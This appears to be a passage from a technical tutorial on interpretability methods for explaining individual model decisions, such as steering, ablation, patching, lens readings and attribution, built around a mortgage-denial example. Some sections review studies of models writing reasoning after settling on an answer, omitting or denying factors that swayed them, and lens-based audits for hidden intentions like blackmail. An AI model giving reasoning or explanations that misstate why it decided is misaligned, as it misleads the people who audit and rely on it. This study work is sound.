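In the earlier three-layer toy model, the scores after layer 2 are 0.5 for "approve" and 1.4 for "deny". Removing the direction that separates the verdicts leaves both scores at 0.95. If layer 3 still adds 0.4 to "deny", the final margin is 0.4 instead of 1.3. The model still denies the loan, but 0.9 of the original margin depended on that direction at layer 2.

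Steering adds a direction, and the number α sets its strength:

h_new = h + α v

The direction can come from a lens, a probe, or the average difference between two groups of texts. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

The effect of an ablation can depend on the layer and on the question. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. When they ablated the "France" direction in the early part of the layers where the lens works, the model could still name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Ablating the same concept in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. If an analyst ablates "risk" at a single layer and the margin doesn't fall, the concept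 may still have had a role elsewhere.

### How an intervention can mislead

Later layers can compensate for an ablation. In the toy model, layer 3 added the same 0.4 after the ablation as before, but in a real model it would respond to its changed input. If it now adds 1.1 to "deny", the final margin is 1.1, and the ablation seems to have reduced the margin by only 0.2. The analyst can check for compensation by holding layer 3's addition at its original value during the ablation, which lowers the margin to 0.4. Letting layer 3 respond shows what happens when the direction is missing, while holding its addition fixed shows how much the direction contributed in the original run.

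Copies of the same information at other positions can hide its role in the same way. In tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* studied directions that seemed to help the model recognise puns and other ambiguous text. Steering against them at any single position had no effect, and ablating them had little effect. Steering against them at several positions made the model recognise the ambiguity less often.

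An intervention can also produce vectors unlike any that the model normally computes. Suppose an attention head adds about 2.0 to the score for "approve" on every application, and 1.9 on this one. Replacing its output with zeros raises the margin by 1.9, which makes the head look decisive. Replacing it with its average lowers the margin by 0.1. Only the 0.1 is specific to this applicant, because the head adds about 2.0 for everyone.

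Steering has the same problem when α is large. An analyst can measure how far real applications spread along the direction and note when the steered vector lies outside that range. The analyst can also check that "approve" and "deny" together still have most of the probability. If they don't, the intervention has damaged the model's ability to answer, and a reversed margin means little.

A poorly matched pair makes the recovery score unreliable. If the two applications differ in three facts, a high score could come from any of them. If they split into different numbers of tokens, a patch can insert a vector at the wrong position. If their margins are almost equal, the score's denominator is close to zero. With margins of 1.3 and 1.2, for example, a shift of 0.05 would count as a recovery of 0.5. Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name will often have nearly equal margins,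 so patching is a poor way to study a name that barely affects the verdict.

Finally, a large enough push in almost any direction can change an output, so the basic control is to repeat the intervention with other directions of the same length. If steering along "risk" raises the margin by 0.9 and random directions typically move it by 0.8, the result is little evidence that risk in particular matters. Random directions are a weak control, though, because many barely overlap with anything the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues also used harder controls, such as vectors the model had produced on unrelated text and, in the test with "France", another concept from the same category. Ablating that other concept had a much smaller effect than ablating the right country.

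*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that errors in a lens probably matter more for interventions than for readings. A lens direction only approximates the model's own representation of a concept, so ablating it removes only part of the concept. Steering harder to compensate also increases the error. The review urges particular caution about interventions on long written answers, where suppressing a concept may only stop the model from writing the word, and the missing word then changes the rest of the text.

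### Swapping an intermediate concept

The strongest evidence that lens readings can correspond to real steps comes from questions with a hidden intermediate answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the Jacobian lens readings, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6.

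The swap exchanges the vector's strengths along two directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the strengths are 3.0 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", they become 0.5 and 3.0. Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at every token position and let the model continue. They tested 50 such questions, chose a random replacement from the same category each time, and counted a success when the answer that fitted the replacement became the most probable. The swap succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

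The "spider" direction might work only because it already contains some of the answer "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. If that swap had worked only because the direction contained some of the answer, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

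They also built a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a part that a few lens vectors could express and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. On 90 questions, they swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | Answer followed the swap |
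|---|---|
| Jacobian lens vectors | 60% |
| The part that lens vectors could express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers rebuilding the concept in a form the lens can read. Holding the part the lens can read fixed prevented this rebuilding, just as holding layer 3 fixed did in the toy model.

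*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers two simpler explanations for such results. First, the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, so swapping one approximately swaps the other. Second, the model may never go through the steps in order. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might separately compute that the answer is French and that it is a capital, then add the two together to get Paris. Under either explanation, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country.

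In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept was clearly more effective at the depths between the two steps, so the reviewer thinks both explanations are unlikely there. The reviewer suspects the weaker result on Qwen, mentioned earlier, arose because the questions were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris. An analyst should therefore run this comparison on the model in question before treating a successful swap as evidence of an intermediate step.

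One of the experiments on Claude resembles a two-way decision. The model was given a series of earlier choices ending in A, told whether the last one had made it happy or sad, and asked to choose A or B. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the choice in both versions. The reviewer found this example particularly convincing because there is no obvious reason for "switch" to appear at that point unless the model was computing its choice. However, this is a single constructed example, and the choice is much simpler than judging a mortgage file.

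In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked different things about them. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps tended to work best where the original concept's lens direction had been strong beforehand. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. When the reading is weak, a failed swap is hard to interpret, because the model may represent the concept in a direction that the lens misses.

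### A mortgage study with equal outcomes

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied steering to the kind of decision in the running example in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft. They wrote 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma 3 12B, a 48-layer model from Google, had to answer A for approval or B for denial.

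The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It gave different verdicts in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. The margins did not differ significantly either.

The internal vectors did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the last-token vector for the White-associated name from the one for the Black-associated name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

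The difference began to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but at both layers it was about 1% of the size of the vectors. Most of the increase therefore reflects the growth of the vectors as a whole. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the fall in the last layer as a final safeguard that suppresses the signal. It could also be an artefact of the software, because the library they used often returns the last vector already normalised, which would shrink the difference regardless of what the model had learned.

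The steering test added multiples of the average difference to the vectors of 32 approved applications with White-associated names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Adding it in early or late layers had little effect, even though the difference was largest in the late layers, so the size of an internal difference was a poor guide to where steering would work.

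They then took the difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. This worked even better than adding the difference from layer 24 itself, and ten times the difference from layer 46 reversed every approval. They conclude that the late difference is a real signal that the model has learned not to use, rather than accumulated noise. But the difference from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same multiple makes a much larger change. Repeating the test with both differences scaled to the same length would show whether the direction or the length was responsible.

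The placebo test has a similar weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals. However, if both names in each pair are drawn at random from one list, their differences mostly cancel out, so we would expect a small average. A stricter placebo would split the names by something irrelevant, such as their length, and scale the average difference to the same size as the original.

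### Steering that works in one direction

Pushing approved applications towards the Black-associated average produced denials, but pushing denied applications towards the White-associated average produced few approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a hidden directional bias that output tests can't detect.

Some of the difference in reversals could come from how far the applications were from the threshold. Suppose steering shifts every application's margin by 3 in whichever direction the analyst chooses. An approval with a margin of 2 becomes a denial, but a denial with a margin of 5 stays a denial. The numbers of reversals could then be very unequal even though the model is equally sensitive in both directions. Reporting the average change in the margin would avoid this problem.

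Another possibility is that any strong push makes this model more likely to deny. The best check is to push approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White-associated average, because that push has exactly the same length. The study includes this condition and reports few reversals, which is evidence against general disruption. However, the paper's description of this result refers to denied applications, while its list of conditions specifies approved ones, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is.

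The pattern also differed between models, so a lender can't assume that a result from one holds for another. In Qwen2.5-14B, outcomes were again equal and the internal difference again grew, but steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below half, so the model was no longer really answering the question.

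Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to identify what the difference represented. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a vector into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often label these features by looking at the texts that activate them. At four layers of Gemma, they looked for features whose activity depended on the applicant's race after accounting for the financial facts. The features they found had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or a set of about 16,000 features may be too small to include it. They showed that the difference could change a decision, but they could not determine what it represented. It might include associations with income or region, or how common the names are.

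### Does an amplified signal explain the decision?

The study shows that adding 40 times the normal difference in a signal related to the applicant's name can reverse a verdict, but the normal difference left the verdict unchanged for nearly all applicants.

Suppose the matched application has a margin of −0.7, so the model approves it, and changing the name raises the margin by 0.02, which isn't enough to reverse the approval. If the effect grows in proportion, steering with 40 times the change that the name makes at layer 24 raises the margin by 0.8, to 0.1, and the model denies the loan. The steering result would be correct, but the name accounted for only 0.02 in the actual decision. The steering change is also about 40% as large as the vector it changes, and no real name changes the vectors that much.

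If a signal didn't change a decision at its normal strength, amplifying it therefore doesn't explain that decision. Amplification shows what the model can do, which matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy it. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal outcomes don't establish that a model is safe to use, because the model may have suppressed an association without removing it. That seems right as a warning about applications or instructions that differ from the ones tested, but it isn't evidence that race decided a particular case.

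Equal outcomes for the two groups don't show that the name had no effect in a particular case. In the 22 pairs with different verdicts, changing the name changed the decision. These reversals favored each group almost equally often, so they aren't evidence of a general preference, and some may have come from the spelling of a particular name. But an applicant in one of those pairs could truthfully say that the model would have decided differently with another name.

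To find out whether the signal mattered in one application, the analyst should remove it instead of amplifying it. If replacing the applicant's position along the race-related direction with the average position leaves the margin at 1.3, that direction had no measurable net effect. Its effects could still have cancelled out, for example if one layer used the signal to raise the margin and a later layer corrected for it. Holding the later layer fixed during the test would reveal this. No steering experiment can determine whether a lender should accept a model that considers race and then corrects for it.

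### Medical features that are inactive at the answer

A study of medical triage illustrates the opposite risk, that of concluding that missing features played no part. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models either wrote a free answer or chose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). The clinical text was identical in both versions, but the format affected accuracy in different directions depending on the model. Free answers were 16.7 percentage points more accurate than letter choices with Gemma 3 4B and 10 points less accurate with Gemma 3 12B.

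The researchers wanted to know whether the format changed how the models represented the patient's condition or only how they turned that representation into an answer. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to medical text. These were active on the patient's description in both formats, but inactive at the answer token, where the model chooses its letter. Probes on the description distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats, scoring 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Urgency was harder to detect at the answer token.

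They also calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered each letter's score at the answer token. The medical features contributed nothing. In both Gemma models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the total, counting positive and negative contributions alike.

The larger Gemma model can't have been responding only to the form; information about the patient must have somehow reached its answers. It chose an acceptable letter in 81.7% of cases, while random letters would be right only 37.5% of the time, even with two acceptable letters in half of the cases.

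The model could have done so in several ways without activating the medical features. Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected three features per layer for distinguishing medical text from other text, not for telling a heart attack from a cold. By the time the model answers, it may represent only "urgent" or "option D". The autoencoders also fail to reproduce part of each vector, about 14% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen3-8B, so some of the information may be in the missing part. The calculation applies direct logit attribution to features, so it ignores effects through later layers, and an inactive feature gets zero by definition.

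The 91% figure also has the same problem as attributing "deny" alone, because it sums contributions to single letters and so includes features that raise A, B, C and D equally.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when the model selects its answer, but they leave open whether clinical information that they didn't measure also differs. An analyst could investigate further with patching, by running an urgent and a non-urgent patient in the same format, moving vectors from one run to the other, and checking at which layer and position this changes the chosen letter. The model may still be difficult to repair. The paper cites separate work on triage with Qwen 2.5 7B in which four kinds of intervention, including steering such features, failed to reliably make the model act on information that it held.

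### Comparing internal tests with edited prompts

White-box sensitivity auditing measures how strongly a decision responds when an analyst changes a concept inside the model, and compares this with the response to changing the same concept in the text. Unlike an ordinary audit that only swaps names, it needs access to the model's internal vectors. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend combining the two kinds of test, which is more informative for a single decision than using either alone.

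For the mortgage applicant, the analyst could replace the name in the text and, in a separate test, keep the original text but shift the vectors along the race-related direction by the amount that real names typically cause. To connect the tests, the analyst can also replace the name and undo the resulting shift along that direction. If the margin returns to its original value, the name affected it through that direction.

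| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Replacing the name changes the margin, and undoing the internal shift restores it | The name affected this decision, at least partly through that direction |
| Replacing the name changes the margin, and undoing the internal shift doesn't restore it | The name affected this decision in another way, perhaps through its spelling |
| Replacing the name has no effect, but steering far beyond the normal range does | The model can respond to the direction, but it didn't decide this case |
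| Neither has an effect | There is no sign of influence, although the direction may not capture the concept |

Each test can detect effects that the other misses. Replacing the name changes the tokens as well as the association, and it leaves other clues about ethnicity in the file, such as a county or an employer. Shifting the model's internal state can affect the association whichever clues it came from, but this depends on having found the right direction.

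Analysts should always report the strength of the internal shift with the result. They can start with a shift equal to the typical difference between real names and increase it gradually until the verdict reverses. A reversal at 1.5 times the typical difference means a slightly unusual name might have the same effect. A reversal that requires 40 times the difference is much more informative about the model's limits than about this applicant.

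## Decisions reached through written reasoning or a series of actions

So far the mortgage model has answered immediately after "Decision:". Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Agents also take a series of actions, such as looking up a credit file, before they decide. In both cases the decision follows hundreds of tokens that the model produced itself.

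Suppose the model writes that a debt ratio of 47% is too high, that a credit score of 668 doesn't make up for it, and that the application therefore fails. The margin at the verdict is 9. If the analyst changes the ratio in the application to 30% but leaves the written reasoning in place, the margin might fall only to 8.8, because the model can still read its earlier statement that the ratio is too high. Attribution from the last token would mostly credit the words "therefore fails", which is correct but useless to the applicant.

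The most direct remedy is to change the application and let the model write its reasoning again. The text varies between runs, so the analyst has to run each version many times. If the model denies the original application in 92 of 100 runs and the version with a 30% ratio in 31 of 100, the change lowers the denial rate by 61 percentage points. This works without access to the weights, but it takes a lot of computation. An exact Shapley calculation on the four fields, with 100 runs for each of the 16 combinations, takes 1,600 complete responses. It also doesn't show which parts of the reasoning contributed to the effect.

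### Carrying credit back through the text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace credit from the verdict through the generated text to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that can score the influence of earlier text on later text:

1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote.
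2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide the remaining scores by their sum, so that each generated sentence has incoming credits that add up to 1.
4. Pass the credit of each generated sentence back to whatever influenced it, until all of it reaches the prompt.

Take two sentences of reasoning and a verdict. The raw scores for sentence 1 are 1.8 for the debt ratio, 0.2 for the credit score and −0.5 for the name. The negative score becomes zero and the others become 0.9 and 0.1. Treating the remaining text the same way might give this:

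| Generated text | Debt ratio | Credit score | Name | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | | |
| Sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | |
| Verdict | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Sentence 2 owes 0.60 of its credit to sentence 1, which owes 0.90 of its own to the debt ratio. The total for the debt ratio in sentence 2 is therefore

0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64

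and the credit score gets the other 0.36. The same step for the verdict gives

debt ratio: 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.61

credit score: 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.34

name: 0.05

The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, keeps only the direct credits from the verdict to the prompt. These are 0.10 for the credit score and 0.05 each for the debt ratio and the name, so the credit score would rank first and the other two would tie.

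With A as the matrix of credits and I as the identity matrix, the whole calculation is

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Each higher power of A covers paths one step longer. An analyst writing their own code should use this form, because the formula that Walker and Ewetz print for a single token, taken literally, covers only paths with at most one intermediate sentence. In the example, that formula would give 0.29, 0.30 and 0.05, which sum to 0.64 and rank the credit score first.

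CAGE was compared with row attribution in tests that delete whole sentences of the prompt. One set of comparisons covered two tasks, answering multi-step questions about long passages (MorehopQA) and listing facts from the prompt, with five attribution methods, two models and two measures. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and 30% at most. On mathematical word problems with four models, it did better in another 40 out of 40, by 16% on average and 37% at most.

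The result is consistent, but the 80 tests aren't independent because they share models and examples. Some of the wins are also tiny. In one, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.185 to 0.184. In the largest win on the first two tasks, a related score fell from 0.305 to 0.215.

The researchers had inserted irrelevant sentences into the word problems, so they could also check the attributions against the sentences known to be relevant. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but its best score was only 0.635. This score partly reflects plausibility, because it assumes that all relevant sentences affect the model about equally.

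Two steps in the construction limit what CAGE can establish about a loan. Setting negative scores to zero removes every fact that counted against the denial. Walker and Ewetz do this because negative credits can cancel or grow unstable as they pass through the graph, and they report that keeping them made the results substantially worse. The division in step 3 also discards the size of the scores. Raw scores of 0.009 and 0.001 become 0.9 and 0.1, as would scores of 9 and 1. A sentence that the application barely influenced therefore still passes all of its credit back to the application.

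They describe the graph as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. For the mortgage decision, the graph takes little compute and helps find the facts worth changing. Rerunning the model with new reasoning then measures their effect.

### Was the answer settled before the reasoning?

If the denial was already fixed before the model wrote anything, the written reasoning would be a justification of the decision rather than its cause. The logit lens seems well suited to checking this, because an analyst can apply it at any point in the text and see whether the answer is already readable.

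Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They split each response into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each one. They treated the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and separately checked whether the answer had appeared in the text so far. Their main measure is the share of steps on which the two checks agree.

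Suppose a response has five steps, and the lens shows the answer from step 2 onwards, but the text states it only in step 5. The two agree at two of the five steps, or 40%: step 1, where neither shows the answer, and step 5, where both do. The answer appears in the lens three steps before it appears in the text.

Average agreement was 61.9%, ranging from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on knowledge questions to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. In 58.0% of the mismatch events, the lens probability hardly changed during the step. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps and conclude that the model had usually settled on its answer and then continued to write plausible reasoning.

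Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe the vector's content. At middle depth, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps, and the lens never found an answer that Patchscopes missed, so Li and colleagues call the lens conservative. But a lens that never found any answer would give the same two results if Patchscopes found one in 24.4% of steps. The agreement rate therefore means little without knowing how often each method detects an answer.

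The 58.0% figure has a similar problem. A mismatch also occurs when the text has already stated the answer but the lens gives it a low probability. This is quite likely at the end of a sentence, where the next token starts another sentence rather than giving the answer. A probability that stays near zero changes as little as one that stays near one, so the main definition of a confabulated step seems to include both cases. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, their term for when the lens settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. This fits poorly with the idea that most confabulated steps follow an early commitment.

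Their experiments on the text are more convincing. Cutting the response off at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of confabulated steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So the final answer did not need much of this text, regardless of what the lens was measuring.

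They also tried to remove the answer's direction from the internal vectors, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for one model. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they tested each 32-billion-parameter configuration on only 20 problems and reported whichever intervention strength (1, 3, 5 or 10) had the largest effect. Also, only a strength of 1 removes the direction. A strength of 10 reverses the vector's component in that direction and makes it nine times as large.

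### A reading that didn't separate the cases

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written reasoning constrains the answer. They took responses that had reached the right answer, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

How often it followed the error depended mainly on how difficult the task was for the model:

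| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed errors far less often. But Jia and Mu kept only its longer responses, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the other models'.

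When applied to Gemma, the logit lens could not distinguish responses that followed the error in the reasoning from those that ignored it. The answer token's average logit differed by only 0.017 between the two groups at the second-to-last layer, and the readings through the layers looked the same. Trained probes that combined vectors from three positions did better, identifying responses that followed the error with 86.2% accuracy and those that ignored it with 79.4%.

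The probes aren't reliable enough to settle an individual case either. The 79.4% score is 12.2 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome, and most of the labels came from another language model. On 198 responses labelled by a person, the same probe scored 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always guessing that the model ignored the error.

Li and colleagues asked when an answer becomes readable, while Jia and Mu asked whether the model would follow its own text if the text were wrong. Their results are compatible, because an answer can be readable early and still change when the reasoning changes. Given Jia and Mu's result, seeing "deny" under the lens halfway through the reasoning doesn't establish that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

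If a model ignores an error introduced into its written reasoning, that doesn't prove the original reasoning was false. The model may have worked through the problem as described, then repeated the work when it met the altered step. Jia and Mu make this point and limit their claim to the text's effect on the answer.

### Applying these tests to one denial

For the mortgage, reading the lens at the end of each sentence is a poor choice. A better one is to stop the reasoning there, add "Decision:" and record the margin. Lanham and colleagues introduced this kind of early answering in 2023. The results for two applications might look like this:

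| Reasoning before "Decision:" | Margin, first application | Margin, second application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| One sentence | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Two sentences | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| All of it | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Without any reasoning, the model would have denied the first application and approved the second, so the reasoning made a difference to the second. The early margin doesn't prove that the model had already decided in either case, because adding "Decision:" may cause it to work out a verdict only then.

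Using the margin also avoids the false matches that come from searching the text. An automatic check for the word "deny" would count "I must approve or deny this application" as stating the verdict.

To test a particular sentence, the analyst can edit it as Jia and Mu did. If the reasoning calls the 47% ratio too high, the analyst can change this to say the ratio is acceptable, delete everything after it, and let the model continue 100 times. If the denials drop from 92 to 40, the model relied on that sentence. If they stay near 92, the model may have gone back to the application or decided on other grounds. Changing the ratio in the application as well would help distinguish these two explanations.

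### Factors that go unmentioned

Written reasons are also claims about the decision, so an analyst can test them like any other explanation. The earlier pair of loan applications, where Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite verdicts and held the same debt ratio against one applicant but excused it for the other, came from a larger search for influences that models don't mention.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated that search. A language model read 30 sample inputs for each task and proposed factors that might matter, such as gender or the tone of the application. The researchers then generated two versions of each input, with and without the factor, had the target model judge both, and compared how often the verdict flipped in each direction. If 200 of 2,500 pairs flip towards approval when the factor is present and 120 flip towards rejection, the factor raises the approval rate by 80/2,500, or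 3.2 percentage points.

They called a factor unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the verdict had flipped. The results for loans included these:

| Factor that raised approvals | Models affected (of 7) | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Signs of good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
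| Minority ethnicity or name | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |

Language and tone are useful discoveries because a conventional discrimination test might not include them. A lender may never think to swap a formal letter for an informal one, even though tone could influence a refusal as much as a name does.

To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain factors, either openly or in secret. The method detected 85% of the secret preferences and correctly excluded all the open ones. However, it can miss cases where a model falsely denies that a factor affected its verdict, which is more misleading than not mentioning the factor. The method counts a factor as mentioned, and can exclude it, even when the model calls it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described applicants' demographics as irrelevant to the loan.

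The edits may also change more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, and some faulty ones may have passed. A shift of 2.8 points across 2,500 applications doesn't show whether one applicant's gender made a difference, so for that applicant the findings are best used as a list of factors to vary.

### Explanations that help predict the next decision

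An explanation that omits an influence can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its decision on a similar case. The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the cases differed in one or two features.

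Five other models predicted the second decision, once with the explanation of the first and once without it. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

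An explanation could help simply because it adds sensible background about heart disease or income. To examine this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's |
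|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That may be right, but the table shows that the advantage is small. An outside model that knew only the case and the answer provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of an explanation's predictive value came from reasons that any capable model could have suggested.

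In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second decision wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders. Gains were much lower on moral dilemmas (6.0%) than on diabetes cases (42.8%).

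These findings do not rule out unmentioned bias in loan decisions. If gender changes the verdict in 40 of 1,000 pairs, an observer who ignores gender loses at most 4 percentage points of accuracy. An explanation that correctly describes the role of the debt ratio can improve predictions by more than that without mentioning gender. Mayne and colleagues call their measure an average-case metric and warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

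The analyst can use the model's stated reasons to decide which facts to change first. But those reasons can't replace testing facts the model didn't mention, because an explanation doesn't show what it leaves out.

### When an agent acts before it decides

An agent's decision can depend on an event several steps earlier. Suppose a lending agent searches for the applicant's credit file, opens the file of someone with the same name, and denies the loan five steps later because of a default in that file. Attribution at the denial step could correctly identify the default as the reason, even though the mistake was in the search.

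*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler failure on live websites. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a description of the page and had to choose an action from a list. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a car, the agent tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

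At the position where the model named the page element, logit lens readings from layers 21 to 27 showed words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in the failed cases, but the right words for the page in valid cases. At layer 24, the lens often showed the Chinese word for "search" before the English word replaced it. This suggests that the model represented a general next action and didn't check it against the page. That is still an interpretation, though, and it doesn't explain why the model failed to use the list.

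Attempts to find the responsible components were less successful. The researchers amplified each feed-forward block tenfold and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were often meaningless strings, whereas the original failures referred to sensible but non-existent search boxes. The best combination strengthened all the heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the failures and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

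Corrupting the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while corrupting the task description left it at 0.67. Patching the original vector back in at the last layer restored the lost probability, but that is nearly guaranteed, as in the earlier patching example. The corruption results show that the list mattered, but not which of its properties caused the agent's error.

Comparable cases were also hard to construct. Aghzal and colleagues removed the chosen action from the list in valid cases, expecting the agent to invent one, but it did so only 38% of the time. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in just 28.1% of cases, and they were often already on different pages. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier, so it could copy the name from its history even when the list was corrupted.

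A probe predicted failures better, distinguishing them from valid actions before the model wrote anything with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of failures and broke 7% of valid actions. In 1,000 actions with 326 failures, that would correct about 277 failures and break about 47 valid actions. But changing the action list's format greatly weakened both the probe and the steering, so the direction had partly captured the format.

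This is one failure in one fairly small model, and a lending agent could behave differently. But it shows why an analyst needs a complete record of what the agent saw and did. With that record, the analyst can restart the lending agent just after the search, give it the correct credit file and let it continue. If the denials stop, the wrong file caused them. The analyst can then look inside the model to investigate a narrower question, such as why it chose that file.

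### Lens readings in behaviour audits

Anthropic has also used Jacobian-lens readings to audit its models' behavior in long transcripts. An auditor can search the readings for suspicious words that the model hasn't written, such as the fragments of "blackmail" mentioned earlier, note where they first appear, and form a hypothesis about what the model was doing.

A suspicious word is a false alarm if the behaviour doesn't depend on what the word seems to indicate. "Blackmail" may appear because the model recognises blackmail in an email it is reading, not because it plans to blackmail anyone. On a loan application, "discrimination" could come from a fair-lending instruction in the prompt. In both cases the lens may correctly show the topic, but an auditor who took the word as a sign of intention would be wrong.

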